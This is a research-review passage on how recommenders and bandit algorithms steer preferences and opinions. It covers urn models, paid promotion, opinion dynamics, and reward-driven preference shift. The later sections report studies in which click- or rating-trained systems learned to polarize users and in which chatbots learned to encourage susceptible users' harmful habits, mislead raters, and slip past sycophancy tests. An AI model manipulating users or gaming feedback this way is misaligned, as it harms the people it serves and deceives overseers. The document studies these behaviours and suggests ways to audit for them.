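So far the operator has decided what each visitor gets, but on a shopping or film site people see everything and choose for themselves. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, study self-interested users who each make a short series of choices. They explore a little for their own benefit, but together they explore too little and regret typically grows in proportion to time, so someone else has to cause the exploration.

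Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences*, study an operator who can do this only by paying. A visitor picks option a with a probability λ that depends on past likes, as in Shah and colleagues' model, and then likes it with probability μ_a. If the operator offers a payment for choosing option a, the probability rises to

(λ + G)/(1 + G),

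where G is the pull of the payment relative to the combined pull of all the options' popularity. With G = 1.5, even a restaurant that almost nobody would have chosen gets 60% of visitors.

Their policy has three phases:

1. **Explore.** Pay visitors to choose the option with the fewest likes, until every option has q·ln T likes.
2. **Build a lead.** Pay visitors to choose the option with the best average, until it has at least half of all likes.
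3. **Stop paying.** Popularity now keeps people choosing the leading option.

The third phase works only if the reinforcement is strong enough. Let F(k) be the pull of an option with k likes. We can imagine that each option has its own clock and that its next like takes a random time, with an average of 1/(μ_a·F(k)). If the sum

1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …

is finite, an option collects infinitely many likes in a finite time on its clock. The first option to do so wins, and by then each of the others has only a finite number of likes and never gets another. For F(k) = k^α, the sum is finite only if α is above 1. At lower powers every option keeps getting likes, so the operator can't rely on popularity to finish the job.

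Zhou and colleagues prove that if α is above 1 and G stays above 1 while the operator is paying, regret and total payment both grow only as ln T. They tested the policy in simulations with like rates of 0.3 and 0.5, a power of 1.5 and the worse option starting 100 to 1 ahead in popularity. Without payments, regret grew linearly. It also grew linearly when the operator paid only during exploration, because the worse option's head start was still too large. With all three phases, it grew logarithmically. In further tests, regret was no longer sublinear when the power was low enough or the payments were weak enough.

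A cost that grows logarithmically can still be large. In the first simulation's setting with 10,000 visitors, the quota is 138 likes per option, and the theorem guarantees only that the operator will pay at most about 4,600 visitors on average.

The condition on G is also restrictive. G compares the payment with popularity, which grows, so a coupon of fixed value has to become more attractive as likes accumulate. Zhou and colleagues assume that it does. If a coupon's attractiveness is proportional to its value alone, the operator has to keep raising the payments, and the total grows as (ln T)^(1+α) instead of ln T.

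### Does the promoted option have to be the best?

An operator who controls what everyone sees can make any option win. In Shah and colleagues' model, a restaurant that the guide never shows gets no likes, so the other restaurant's share tends to 1 even if it is worse. Quality affects only how quickly this happens. With the like rates above, α = 1 and one ball each at the start, reaching a 90% share takes about 21 visitors on average if the guide shows only restaurant 1, and about 36 if it shows only restaurant 2.

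Quality matters more when people choose for themselves. Zhou and colleagues' proof that the lead will last assumes that the leading option is also the better one. When the leading option is worse, we can use the general theory of urns in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023), which covers options that differ in inherent attractiveness as well as in popularity, such as competing car technologies. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the chance that the next like goes to option a is proportional to μ_a·N_a^α, so the like rate μ_a corresponds to attractiveness.

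Once there are many likes, the theory predicts that restaurant 2 will almost certainly win if

N_2/N_1 > (μ_1/μ_2)^(1/(α−1)).

With like rates of 0.5 for restaurant 1 and 0.3 for restaurant 2, the worse restaurant needs the following lead when payments stop:

| Power α | Share of popularity that restaurant 2 needs |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | No lead is enough |
| 1.1 | 99.4% |
| 1.5 | 73.5% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
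| 3 | 56.4% |

An owner promoting restaurant 2 therefore can't stop at half, as the policy above does. The payments must also be large enough to offset the difference in quality, and a G above 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, is sufficient. This owner can skip the exploration phase because the target is already fixed. Once restaurant 2 has won, it stays ahead without further payments, and 30% of visitors like their meal instead of 50%. If F grows exponentially, quality stops mattering in large populations with equally strong feedback, and the option in the lead wins.

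At α = 1, the better restaurant always catches up, but this can take a very long time. If the owner stops paying when restaurant 2 has 900 of 1,000 balls, restaurant 1 catches up only after about 48,000 more likes. Zhou and colleagues say that the shares at α = 1 settle at random positive values, but this is true only if the like rates are equal. When α is below 1, the push has no lasting effect. At α = 0.5, for example, restaurant 1 ends with about 74% of all likes from any starting point.

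When two options are equally good, a small lead is usually enough to win. Gottfried and Grosskinsky review a formula for the chance that the leader wins. If two equally good restaurants have 100 likes each and the power is 1.5, giving one of them 20 extra likes raises its chance of taking the whole town from 50% to about 97%. If the power is 2 and each restaurant starts with one like, there is a 54% chance that whichever gets the next like also gets every later one.

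### When showing one option changes the others

In these models, showing an option never makes people like it less, but repetition can also bore people. In *Influential Bandits* (Sato and Ito, 2025), each recommendation can change the expected losses of all the options, where a loss might be the number of stars a rating falls short of five. Showing option i adds A_ij, an entry of a matrix A, to the expected loss of option j from then on.

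Losses can keep growing in this model, so the worst possible regret is of order T² instead of T. Sato and Ito prove that the standard algorithm, the loss-minimizing version of UCB, comes close to this, with regret of at least order T²/(ln T)². Their example has no randomness and two options, which both start with a loss of 1. Showing option 1 adds 1 to both losses, while showing option 2 adds 1 to option 1's loss and 2 to option 2's.

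The best plan is to show only option 1. When the algorithm shows option 1, it records the rise in that option's loss but not the rise in option 2's loss. The old figure for option 2 soon looks better, so the algorithm switches back to it. By round 105 it has shown option 2 nineteen times. Its regret is n(n − 1)/2, where n is the total number of times it shows option 2, and n grows at least as fast as T/ln T.

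In Shah and colleagues' model, the algorithm makes the opposite mistake and stops choosing the best option. Both mistakes happen because the algorithm averages old reactions with new ones.

Sato and Ito's alternative keeps only the latest observed loss for each option and subtracts from it the number of rounds since that observation, because a loss can fall by at most 1 per round. It then shows the option with the lowest result. With K options, its regret is at most of order K·T·ln T.

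No algorithm can guarantee less than linear regret, because a single wrong choice can permanently lower later rewards. In a second example, showing option 1 once lowers the reward from every later showing of option 2. An algorithm with no prior information may show option 1 first, and its regret is then about T/4 even if every later choice is optimal.

The theory covers fatigue but not reinforcement, because it requires A to be positive semi-definite, which implies that showing an option never lowers that option's own loss. To check the model, Sato and Ito fitted it to the film ratings of 73 very active users and predicted each person's last rating. The mean squared error was 0.572, against 0.616 for a model with fixed tastes, but the difference was not statistically significant. On average, the fitted model showed fatigue within horror and within comedy, but watching a comedy increased enjoyment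 of horror. When they dropped the restriction on A, the error fell slightly, to 0.566, and the results suggested that some people come to like a genre more as they watch it. An owner who relies on repetition would need to know whether fatigue or reinforcement is stronger for the target option.

### Early pushes and early errors

If reinforcement is strong, a short campaign at the start can permanently settle what a population prefers. A learning algorithm can do the same by accident. If a guide's first few recommendations of restaurant 1 happen to go to people who wanted restaurant 2, the town may come to prefer restaurant 2, just as it would after a paid campaign for restaurant 2. The final shares look the same either way, so an auditor would need records of the early recommendations and payments to identify the cause.

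Early popularity can also be misleading. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) examines cases in which one option takes over unusually late. It finds that in these cases, if the winner's feedback is much stronger than the loser's, the loser typically gets most of the early choices and then suddenly gets no more.

An operator can avoid letting early chance decide the outcome by keeping the options balanced until there is enough evidence, which takes about 510 of the 30,000 visitors in the example above. This precaution matters less if people forget. Shah and colleagues note that the effect of earlier successes might eventually fade if visitors have limited memory, and that some populations may never come to prefer a single option because popularity puts people off.

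## Social networks, many options and rival recommenders

In the two-option model, visitors to the town never talk to each other, they eat wherever the guide sends them, and no other guide competes for their trust. Some of the earlier results also hold in more realistic towns, but the greedy rule can fail with just three restaurants.

### More than two options

Suppose the town has N restaurants and N types of visitor, each with a different favourite. Nadkarni and colleagues extend the growing urn of the decreasing-influence model to this case, with one colour for each restaurant. A like still adds a ball for the restaurant shown. A dislike needs a new rule, because there is now more than one other restaurant. It adds a ball for the visitor's favourite or, if the guide sent them to their favourite, for one of the other N − 1 restaurants, picked at random.

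Nadkarni and colleagues prove that the following rule gains the most target supporters from the current visitor:

- Show a type 1 user option 1 if b_11 is larger than 1 − b_1k for every other option k. Otherwise, show the option that type 1 users like least.
- Show a type i user option 1 if b_i1 is larger than (1 − b_ii)/(N − 1). Otherwise, show option i.

With N = 2, this is the earlier two-option rule. Extra options make hiding the target from other restaurants' supporters less useful, because their disappointment helps the target only one time in N − 1. In the original restaurant town, the guide sends type 2 visitors to restaurant 2 because 40% of them dislike it. If the town had four restaurants, such a visit would help restaurant 1 with probability only 0.13, less than the 0.2 from recommending restaurant 1.

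With more restaurants, the guide has more bad ones to choose from, so hiding the target from its own supporters becomes more attractive. If type 1 visitors have a 90% chance of liking restaurant 1 and only a 5% chance of liking restaurant 4, the owner of restaurant 1 should send them to restaurant 4, because a visit there adds a ball for restaurant 1 with probability 0.95.

Nadkarni and colleagues simulated populations with three, four and five options, in which people like their favourite with probability 0.9 and any other option with probability 0.7 (0.6 in the four-option case). They used Thompson sampling, which here draws a full set of response rates from the current beliefs and applies the rule to it. The target share reached about 80% in all three cases, not far below the share achieved by a policy given the true rates.

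With these rates the rule shows everyone the target, and the limiting share is 87.5% (86% with four options). The number of options doesn't affect this limit, but it greatly affects what steering achieves, since serving would leave five equally liked restaurants with 20% each. Visitors barely notice the change in this example, because the satisfaction rate falls only from 90% to 87.5%.

### Converting people by way of a third option

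With two options, the rule that gains most from the current visitor is also the best in the long run. Nadkarni and colleagues don't prove this for three or more, and it is false in general. Consider a population with these response rates:

| User type | Likes option 1 | Likes option 2 | Likes option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Type 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Type 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

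Type 2 users rarely like option 1, but they like option 3, and people who prefer option 3 are easy to win over to option 1. The greedy rule does not use this indirect route. It shows option 1 to everyone, because a type 2 user shown option 1 adds a target ball with probability 0.05, compared with 0.025 for option 2. Alternatively, the guide can show option 3 to type 2 users and option 1 to everyone else. Type 2 users then never add a target ball directly.

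When the process starts with ten balls, all for option 2, the greedy rule has the higher average target share after each of the first two visitors, but the detour has the higher average from the third visitor onwards. After 1,000 visitors, the expected target share is 86% with the detour and 19% with the greedy rule. As the number of visitors grows, these shares approach 92% and 65% respectively.

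The earlier proofs fail here because they count only the target's supporters. That is enough with two options, since everyone else is of the same type. With three, the others can be of different types, and an urn full of type 3 supporters is far better for the owner than one full of type 2 supporters.

Reinforcement learning, with the states and actions defined as before and a new target ball as the reward, can in principle find such detours. A learner that maximizes only the immediate reward learns the greedy rule, but one that also estimates the value of the next state would learn that a ball for option 3 tends to produce target balls later. This is difficult to learn because the number of possible urns grows quickly with the number of options, and each campaign passes through only a few of those urns.

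Nadkarni and colleagues leave regret with more than two options an open problem. Solving it for one-step regret wouldn't be enough, because one-step regret is measured against the greedy rule. In the example, a guide that follows the greedy rule has zero one-step regret, but after 1,000 visitors it is 67 percentage points behind the detour.

### People who influence one another

Models of social networks usually represent an opinion as a number, for example from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour). In the DeGroot model, the simplest of these, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. If two friends start at −1 and 1 and each gives both opinions equal weight, they both move to 0.

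The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds stubbornness. Each person has a fixed *innate* opinion and an *expressed* opinion, which they keep updating to a weighted average of their innate opinion and the opinions others express. If the two friends have innate opinions of −1 and 1, and each weights their own innate opinion and the other's expressed opinion equally, their expressed opinions settle at −1/3 and 1/3.

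In the DeGroot model, a single push by an operator can permanently change the opinion people eventually agree on. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the final opinions depend only on the innate opinions and the network, so the effect of a push wears off unless the operator keeps pushing.

In *Speaking of Opinions*, Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026) review models in which people move towards the opinions of others, often only those close to their own. Without intervention, such populations tend to split into clusters. They prove that an operator who can apply separate pressure to each person can bring the whole population to any chosen opinion from any starting point, though extreme targets, such as 0.95, take substantially longer. They note that few operators would have the resources to treat everyone individually.

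### Steering on a budget

*On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner with a limited budget. In each round, the planner allocates an amount u_i to person i, which moves that person's opinion a fraction h_i·u_i of the way to the target, where h_i is the person's susceptibility. Everyone then averages their opinion with their neighbours'.

Let C be the total budget, S the sum of 1/h_i over all people, and e_0 the distance from the target of the person who starts furthest away. If the planner has enough rounds, it can bring everyone to within ε of the target as long as

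ε ≥ e_0·e^(−C/S).

Suppose that in a population of ten, eight people have a susceptibility of 0.5, two have 0.1, and the person furthest from the target starts 0.6 away. This gives S = 8·2 + 2·10 = 36. A budget of 36 guarantees an error of at most 0.22, and a budget of 72 guarantees at most 0.08. The two resistant people account for 20 of the 36 units in S, so more than half of the budget goes to a fifth of the population.

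The condition is sufficient but quite pessimistic. It covers planners who spread the budget thinly over many rounds, which in this model works less well than one large push. For a budget of 18, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.36, but spending it all in one round moves everyone halfway to the target and leaves an error of at most 0.30. The condition also ignores neighbours' influence. If all ten people give equal weight to everyone's opinion, small pushes on only the eight receptive people achieve 1.8 times as much per unit of budget as pushes on all ten.

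Paul and colleagues then suppose that the planner doesn't know the susceptibilities. Their algorithm predicts each round's opinions from its current estimates, compares them with the opinions people express, and corrects the estimates in proportion to the error. This works only while people are some distance from the target, because someone who already holds the target opinion doesn't move when pushed, whatever their susceptibility, so the push yields no information about it.

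The algorithm therefore alternates between pushes that measure susceptibility and pushes that close the gap, and it measures at ever smaller distances from the target. At a preset point it stops measuring and relies on its latest estimates. Paul and colleagues prove that opinions still converge to the target despite the remaining error in the estimates, as long as no push is too large. Not knowing the susceptibilities exactly does make the campaign less efficient. In their simulations, a planner who knew them ended closer to the target for the same money.

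Information runs out in the network, which is a second reason to experiment early, in addition to influence running out in the growing urn.

### Recommendations that ask too much

In the budget model, a push works equally well on a supporter and on an opponent. The model of Grünter and colleagues, in which people give less weight to recommendations far from their own opinion, drops this assumption. A person with opinion x who receives recommendation u moves to

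a·(average of neighbours' opinions) + (1 − a)·u·e^(−α(u − x)²),

where a is the weight of social influence and a larger α means a narrower range of acceptable recommendations.

The optimal greedy policy described earlier addresses each person separately. Grünter and colleagues also study a broadcast, in which everyone receives the same recommendation in every round and the operator wants opinions to reach 1. Under a mild broadcast, the population settles at the recommended opinion. If α is above 2, two more resting points appear beyond a threshold. One is unstable, but the other is stable and far from the target, so the population can get stuck there.

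With α = 4, the threshold is 0.78. If everyone starts at 0, a broadcast of 0.75 eventually brings them to 0.75, but a broadcast of 0.9 leaves them at about 0.05, and a broadcast of 1 at about 0.02. The population would have to start above roughly 0.55 to benefit from the 0.9 broadcast.

This sharp reversal is partly due to the form of the equation. When someone rejects a recommendation completely, the second term becomes zero, which pulls the person's opinion towards 0 instead of leaving it where it was. If rejected advice had no effect, a united population could settle only at the recommended opinion. An excessive broadcast would then be slow, but it wouldn't trap anyone. This model can't establish whether strong messages backfire with real people.

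The personalized policy avoids the trap by recommending opinions only a little ahead of each person's own. With α = 4, it shows someone at 0 a recommendation of 0.35 and someone at 0.5 a recommendation of 0.68, and it recommends the target only to people past 0.875. This brings everyone to the target from any starting point. The operator needs to know each person's current opinion and α, but not who talks to whom.

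If the operator knows only a range for α, the safe choice is to plan for the largest value, which assumes the least receptive population. This slows convergence but guarantees it. In a simulation with a true value of 7 and a range of 3 to 10, planning for 10 reached the target, but planning for 3 did not.

### Bandits that reduce polarization

The same methods can instead bring people closer together without choosing the opinion they should agree on. *Online Minimization of Polarization and Disagreement via Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (Cinus, Kuroki and colleagues, 2025) considers a platform that can change how strongly its users are connected. The goal is to minimize the sum of polarization and disagreement under the Friedkin–Johnsen model. *Polarization* is the sum of squared distances between expressed opinions and their average. *Disagreement* is the sum of squared differences between the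 expressed opinions of connected people, weighted by the strength of each connection.

If the two friends with innate opinions of −1 and 1 have no contact, the total is 2, all of it polarization. The total falls to 2/3 with a connection of strength 1 and to 2/7 with a connection of strength 3. The best network for a large population is much harder to find because it depends on everyone's innate opinions, which the platform can't see.

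In each round, the learner chooses one of a fixed list of possible networks, lets opinions settle and observes a single noisy total for the whole population. An ordinary linear bandit algorithm would have to learn a separate coefficient for every pair of users, but each coefficient is a product of the users' innate opinions, so there are far fewer unknowns than coefficients. Cinus and colleagues first try networks at random to get a rough estimate of the pattern of innate opinions, then run a linear bandit algorithm on the smaller problem that remains. For 1,024 users, this cuts the dimension from about a million to 2,047.

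The regret against the best fixed network is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and grows with the number of users. The bound is weak if the available networks are too similar to tell apart. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with 8 and 16 users, the method had lower regret than the ordinary linear bandit and came close to a version that was given the pattern in advance.

The regret problems of the growing urn don't arise here, because opinions settle afresh in every round from innate opinions that never change. A bad network therefore affects only the round in which it is used. If networks also changed innate opinions, √T regret would no longer show that the learner had done little damage. The same approach would search for the most divisive network if the sign of the objective were reversed.

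### Users who hold back

In the models discussed so far, people react to every recommendation. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who notices their opinion drifting and can decide not to click. A click moves the user to a weighted average of their innate opinion, their current opinion and the recommendation. Without a click, the user drifts back towards the innate opinion.

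In the main example, the innate opinion has weight 0.25, the current opinion 0.2 and the recommendation 0.55. The user starts at −1 and the platform always recommends 1. The analysis compares three habits:

- A user who always clicks ends at 0.375, on the other side of the issue.
- A user who clicks less and less, and finally not at all, returns to −1.
- An adaptive user works in blocks of eight recommendations and clicks less in the next block only if their opinion at the end of the current one is at least 0.1 from where it began.

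With the paper's settings, the adaptive user goes from eight clicks per block to five and then stays at two. If the user values enjoyment and a stable opinion equally, and each click gives one unit of enjoyment, the adaptive user's long-run payoff is about 0.12, compared with −0.19 for the user who always clicks and zero for the one who stops. But the adaptive user's opinion is close to −1 only at the end of each block. In the middle of the block, just after the two clicks, it is 0.32.

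Mollabagher and Naghizadeh leave a platform that adjusts to such users for future work. A platform that knew a user's tolerance could recommend content only slightly different from the user's innate opinion. With the weights above, a constant recommendation of −0.86 moves the user's opinion by just under 0.1, which never reduces clicks. Such resistance limits how far an operator can steer someone, but a patient operator can steer them to the limit of their tolerance without losing clicks.

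Recommendations can also influence a user through friends, even after the user has stopped clicking on them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), by the same two researchers, models a network in which one user adapts and everyone else always clicks. Each time this user's opinion is further from their innate opinion than they tolerate, they divide their probability of clicking by a constant, and they never raise it again. If always clicking would push their opinion past that tolerance, the probability tends to zero.

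The user's opinion still doesn't return to where it started. If all the user's friends also began at −1 and have moved to 0.375 under the same weights as before, the user who has stopped clicking settles at −0.39. Refusing every recommendation has prevented only a little over half of the drift. The calculation assumes that the user has no influence on the friends, so it doesn't cover what would happen if many people stopped clicking together.

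### Rival recommenders

A dissatisfied user may also turn to another recommender. This matters most for populations like C and D, where steering disappoints most users. Nadkarni and colleagues add a second recommender that steers people toward option 2. Each recommender's popularity is tracked separately for each type of user, and a new user picks a recommender with probability proportional to its popularity among users of the same type. A like raises the popularity of the chosen recommender, and a dislike raises the popularity of the other.

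In the simulations, both recommenders optimise only for steering. Each follows its own optimal rule, so they always show a given type of user opposite options. Nadkarni and colleagues find two outcomes, depending on the response rates. If one recommender's rule shows all users their favourite, that recommender becomes dominant among both types. If each recommender shows a single option to everyone, each becomes dominant among one type.

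The popularity record is another growing urn, so its long-run shares can be calculated for the four populations in the simulations. (This assumes that the update rule is the same for both recommenders. The paper prints it for only one.)

| Response rates (b_11, b_12, b_21, b_22) | First recommender's share of type 1 / type 2 users | Target share without a rival | Target share with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
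| 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 | 86% / 67% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 25% / 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 62.5% / 33% | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 33% / 67% | 0.67 | 0.50 |

One recommender dominates in each of the first two populations, while users in the last two are divided between recommenders. The division is milder than in the paper's description, where the "vast majority" of each type uses one recommender. In the last population, most type 1 users even choose the recommender that works against their favourite, option 1, because it shows them that option. It shows everyone option 1 because its operator gains more from dislikes of option 1 than from likes of option 2.

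Competition protects users most in the second population. Without a rival, the first recommender would show all users the option they like less and still bring 75% of them to prefer option 1. With a rival that shows people their favourites, the first recommender keeps only a sixth of all users, and the share preferring option 1 falls to 33%.

The first recommender could win users back by showing people their favourites too. It would then have half of all users instead of a sixth, but the target share would fall further, to 0.25. An operator who cares only about the target share should therefore keep steering, even though most users leave. One who also earns money from users must weigh the 8 percentage points of target share gained by steering against the 33 percentage points of market share lost. Steering is worthwhile only if a point of target share is worth more than four times as much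 as a point of market share. Nadkarni and colleagues leave open what happens when both recommenders weigh the two goals this way.

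## Systems that shift preferences without being told to

A recommender rewarded only for clicks can learn during training to steer users towards a target that no operator picked. If some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, the system can get more clicks later by moving users towards them. The result is a *preference shift*, a change in what users want caused by the system's own choices.

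Suppose the owner of the restaurant guide has no stake in either restaurant and wants only to maximise likes. In population B, where steering ends with slightly more satisfied visitors than serving does, sending a type 2 visitor to restaurant 1 instead of restaurant 2 loses 0.1 of a like today. It also raises the chance of converting the visitor from 0.3 to 0.6, and type 1 visitors are easier to please. In a fixed urn of ten balls, the later likes outweigh the loss only if the guide counts at least the next 27 visitors and serves them normally. A guide that counts only today's like therefore sends the visitor to restaurant 2, but the same guide starts moving the town towards restaurant 1 if it counts likes over enough future visitors.

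### How far ahead the system looks

The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count in training. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would enjoy them once he believed them. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one. Its total is positive from the third step, so with any horizon longer than two steps its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. For a class of models with two possible sets of preferences, they prove that a long enough horizon always makes changing the user the best policy if the changed user yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one could.

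No choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A short horizon rules out plans that take many steps and plans that lower reward at first to raise it later, but it doesn't rule out influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait earns a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only the next reaction always selects it, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

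Short-horizon systems can also change people's preferences without any incentive to do so. If users come to like whatever they see, accurate recommendations will gradually narrow their tastes.

### The founding simulations

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether designers can rely on short-horizon training to prevent deliberate influence. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and they built small tests to see what makes a learner act on it. In one test, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next reward by a full point. A program that optimizes only the current reward should therefore defect.

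Plain short-horizon learners defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher and were kept, so cooperation often spread, although each learner was still learning only from its current reward. A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender retains the most users selects in a similar way, even if it trains each version only on the next click.

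Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes cooperated even without selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. It usually repeats its last action, so most of its data come from cooperating after cooperating (reward 0) or defecting after defecting (reward −1/2), which makes cooperating look better.

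Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose users become more interested in the topics they see and visit more often if they like what the site shows them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, so a test on a weak version of a system could miss the problem.

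Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a Q-learner with a long horizon to recommend 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The reward was clicks. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, a rule loosely based on research into social media. A "strong left" user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one initially yields 0.3 fewer clicks on average, but a series of right-wing articles can raise the click rate on later left-wing articles to as much as 75%, the maximum the simulation allows.

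The Q-learner found this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence working out the user's leaning, the second quarter mostly showing the opposing side, and the second half showing the user's own side. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users, but gave centrists what they already preferred because it had no way to polarize them. It also used the strategy on types of user that were not in its training. But a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then kept to the source with the best average earned similar rewards, so polarizing people gained the operator little.

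*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short and long horizons. Its simulated users drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. Some preferences make users' choices more predictable, which makes those users more profitable. The table gives total engagement over a sequence of recommendations. The last two columns score the same recommendations by users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed under a random recommender.

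| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with a penalty on preference shift | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by concentrating users' preferences in one region. Its recommendations had almost no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

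### From recommenders to chatbots

Companies have since continued to adopt longer horizons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for longer-term engagement that Pinterest now uses in several parts of its site. These rewards increased engagement and retention in live tests. One rewards recommendations that lead people to use the site in ways that go beyond their established interests, so it counts a change in the user as a success. Such changes may well be welcome, but the incentive to change users that appeared in the simulations now exists in a large commercial system.

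Newer work extends the problem to chatbots. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), developers repeatedly retrain many language models on new batches of user feedback, and a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI drew attention to one of the risks, sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

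Nothing in the training discourages this split. What the chatbot tells susceptible users affects only their own ratings, so it gets the highest total rating by treating the two groups differently whenever the conversation shows which group a user belongs to. The background descriptions made susceptible users sound gullible or dependent, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that cue. Harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

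Most of this is closer to flattery than to steering. The conversations had only one or two steps, and in the therapy setting the chatbot exploited inclinations that users already had. The closest case to a preference shift involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. They rated the chatbot higher if they went ahead and enjoyed it, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show whether longer horizons make chatbots more manipulative.

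### Do the simulations assume their result?

A sceptic can object that simulated users do whatever researchers program them to do. Krueger and colleagues state that the shifts in their simulated news site happen "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarization into their user model, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive.

These experiments test learning algorithms, not people: they assume that preferences can move and examine whether an algorithm trained only to collect clicks will learn to exploit this. The assumption doesn't guarantee that it will. In the tests by Krueger and colleagues, the same environment produced good or bad behaviour depending on the training method. For chatbots, Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters even if only a few real users reward harmful answers. They also cite a user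 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters about whether an answer was correct.

This answers the objection about the algorithms, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is outside a simulation. The recommender studies above model users as passive. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh let users in their model limit their own drift by clicking less, and cite large surveys in which people report behaving strategically with recommenders. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

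### How an auditor could look for steering

An auditor can detect this kind of steering only by examining what the system does, because its objective includes only clicks or ratings.

**The auditor can compare the system with a short-horizon version**, retrained to optimize only the next reaction, by checking what each recommends to the same users. Differences show where the system gives up clicks now to get more later. This test approximates a definition by Kasirzadeh and Evans, under which a system exploits user tampering if it ever recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. The comparison can mislead in both directions. A long-horizon system may differ only because it avoids clickbait, and a short-horizon version may itself be steering. In population A, steering and serving lead to identical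 recommendations.

**Simulate how preferences would develop.** Carroll and colleagues propose doing this before a system goes live:

1. Train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, so that it infers their preferences and predicts their next choice.
2. Let the new recommender interact with this model and record how the simulated preferences change.
3. Repeat with a random recommender as a neutral baseline.
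4. Check whether the new recommender's choices would still have value for users whose preferences had developed under the baseline.

In their tests, the method ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one, the long-horizon recommender without a penalty. Its three scores in the table above sum to 6.33, but the learned model estimated 8.91. For the penalized version, the estimate was slightly too low (14.87 instead of 16.05). The method also requires an assumption about how people choose given their preferences, which is hard to check on real users.

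If a platform keeps a random group of users on its old system, an auditor can test the new model on both these held-out users and the users exposed to it. A formula by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner then separates learning from steering, where steering is the new model's error on the held-out users minus its error on its own users. Suppose the old model is wrong 35% of the time on the held-out users, and the new model is wrong 30% of the time on them and 20% on its own users. Then 5 points of the improvement come from better prediction and 10 from changes in the users.

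Simpler comparisons of engagement are easy to misread because the recommender also learns from the experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, explains that a temporary campaign for one kind of content produces data on people who had rarely seen it. The recommender updates on this data, and engagement can stay high after the campaign because the feed now fits tastes that people already had. An auditor could mistake this for a preference shift. Showing both groups the same fixed set of items afterwards would help distinguish a change in preferences from a better-matched feed.

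Average scores are a poor guide to whether a system treats susceptible users differently. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to flag their manipulative chatbots. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same as before training. Reading random conversations isn't reliable either, since at that rate a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including no susceptible user. A better test is to run the same conversation twice, changing only the details that suggest how easily the user is influenced, and compare the answers. The conversations have to resemble those used in training, which usually only the developer has. Using another language model to judge the answers worked for blatant harm, but it often missed subtle manipulation.

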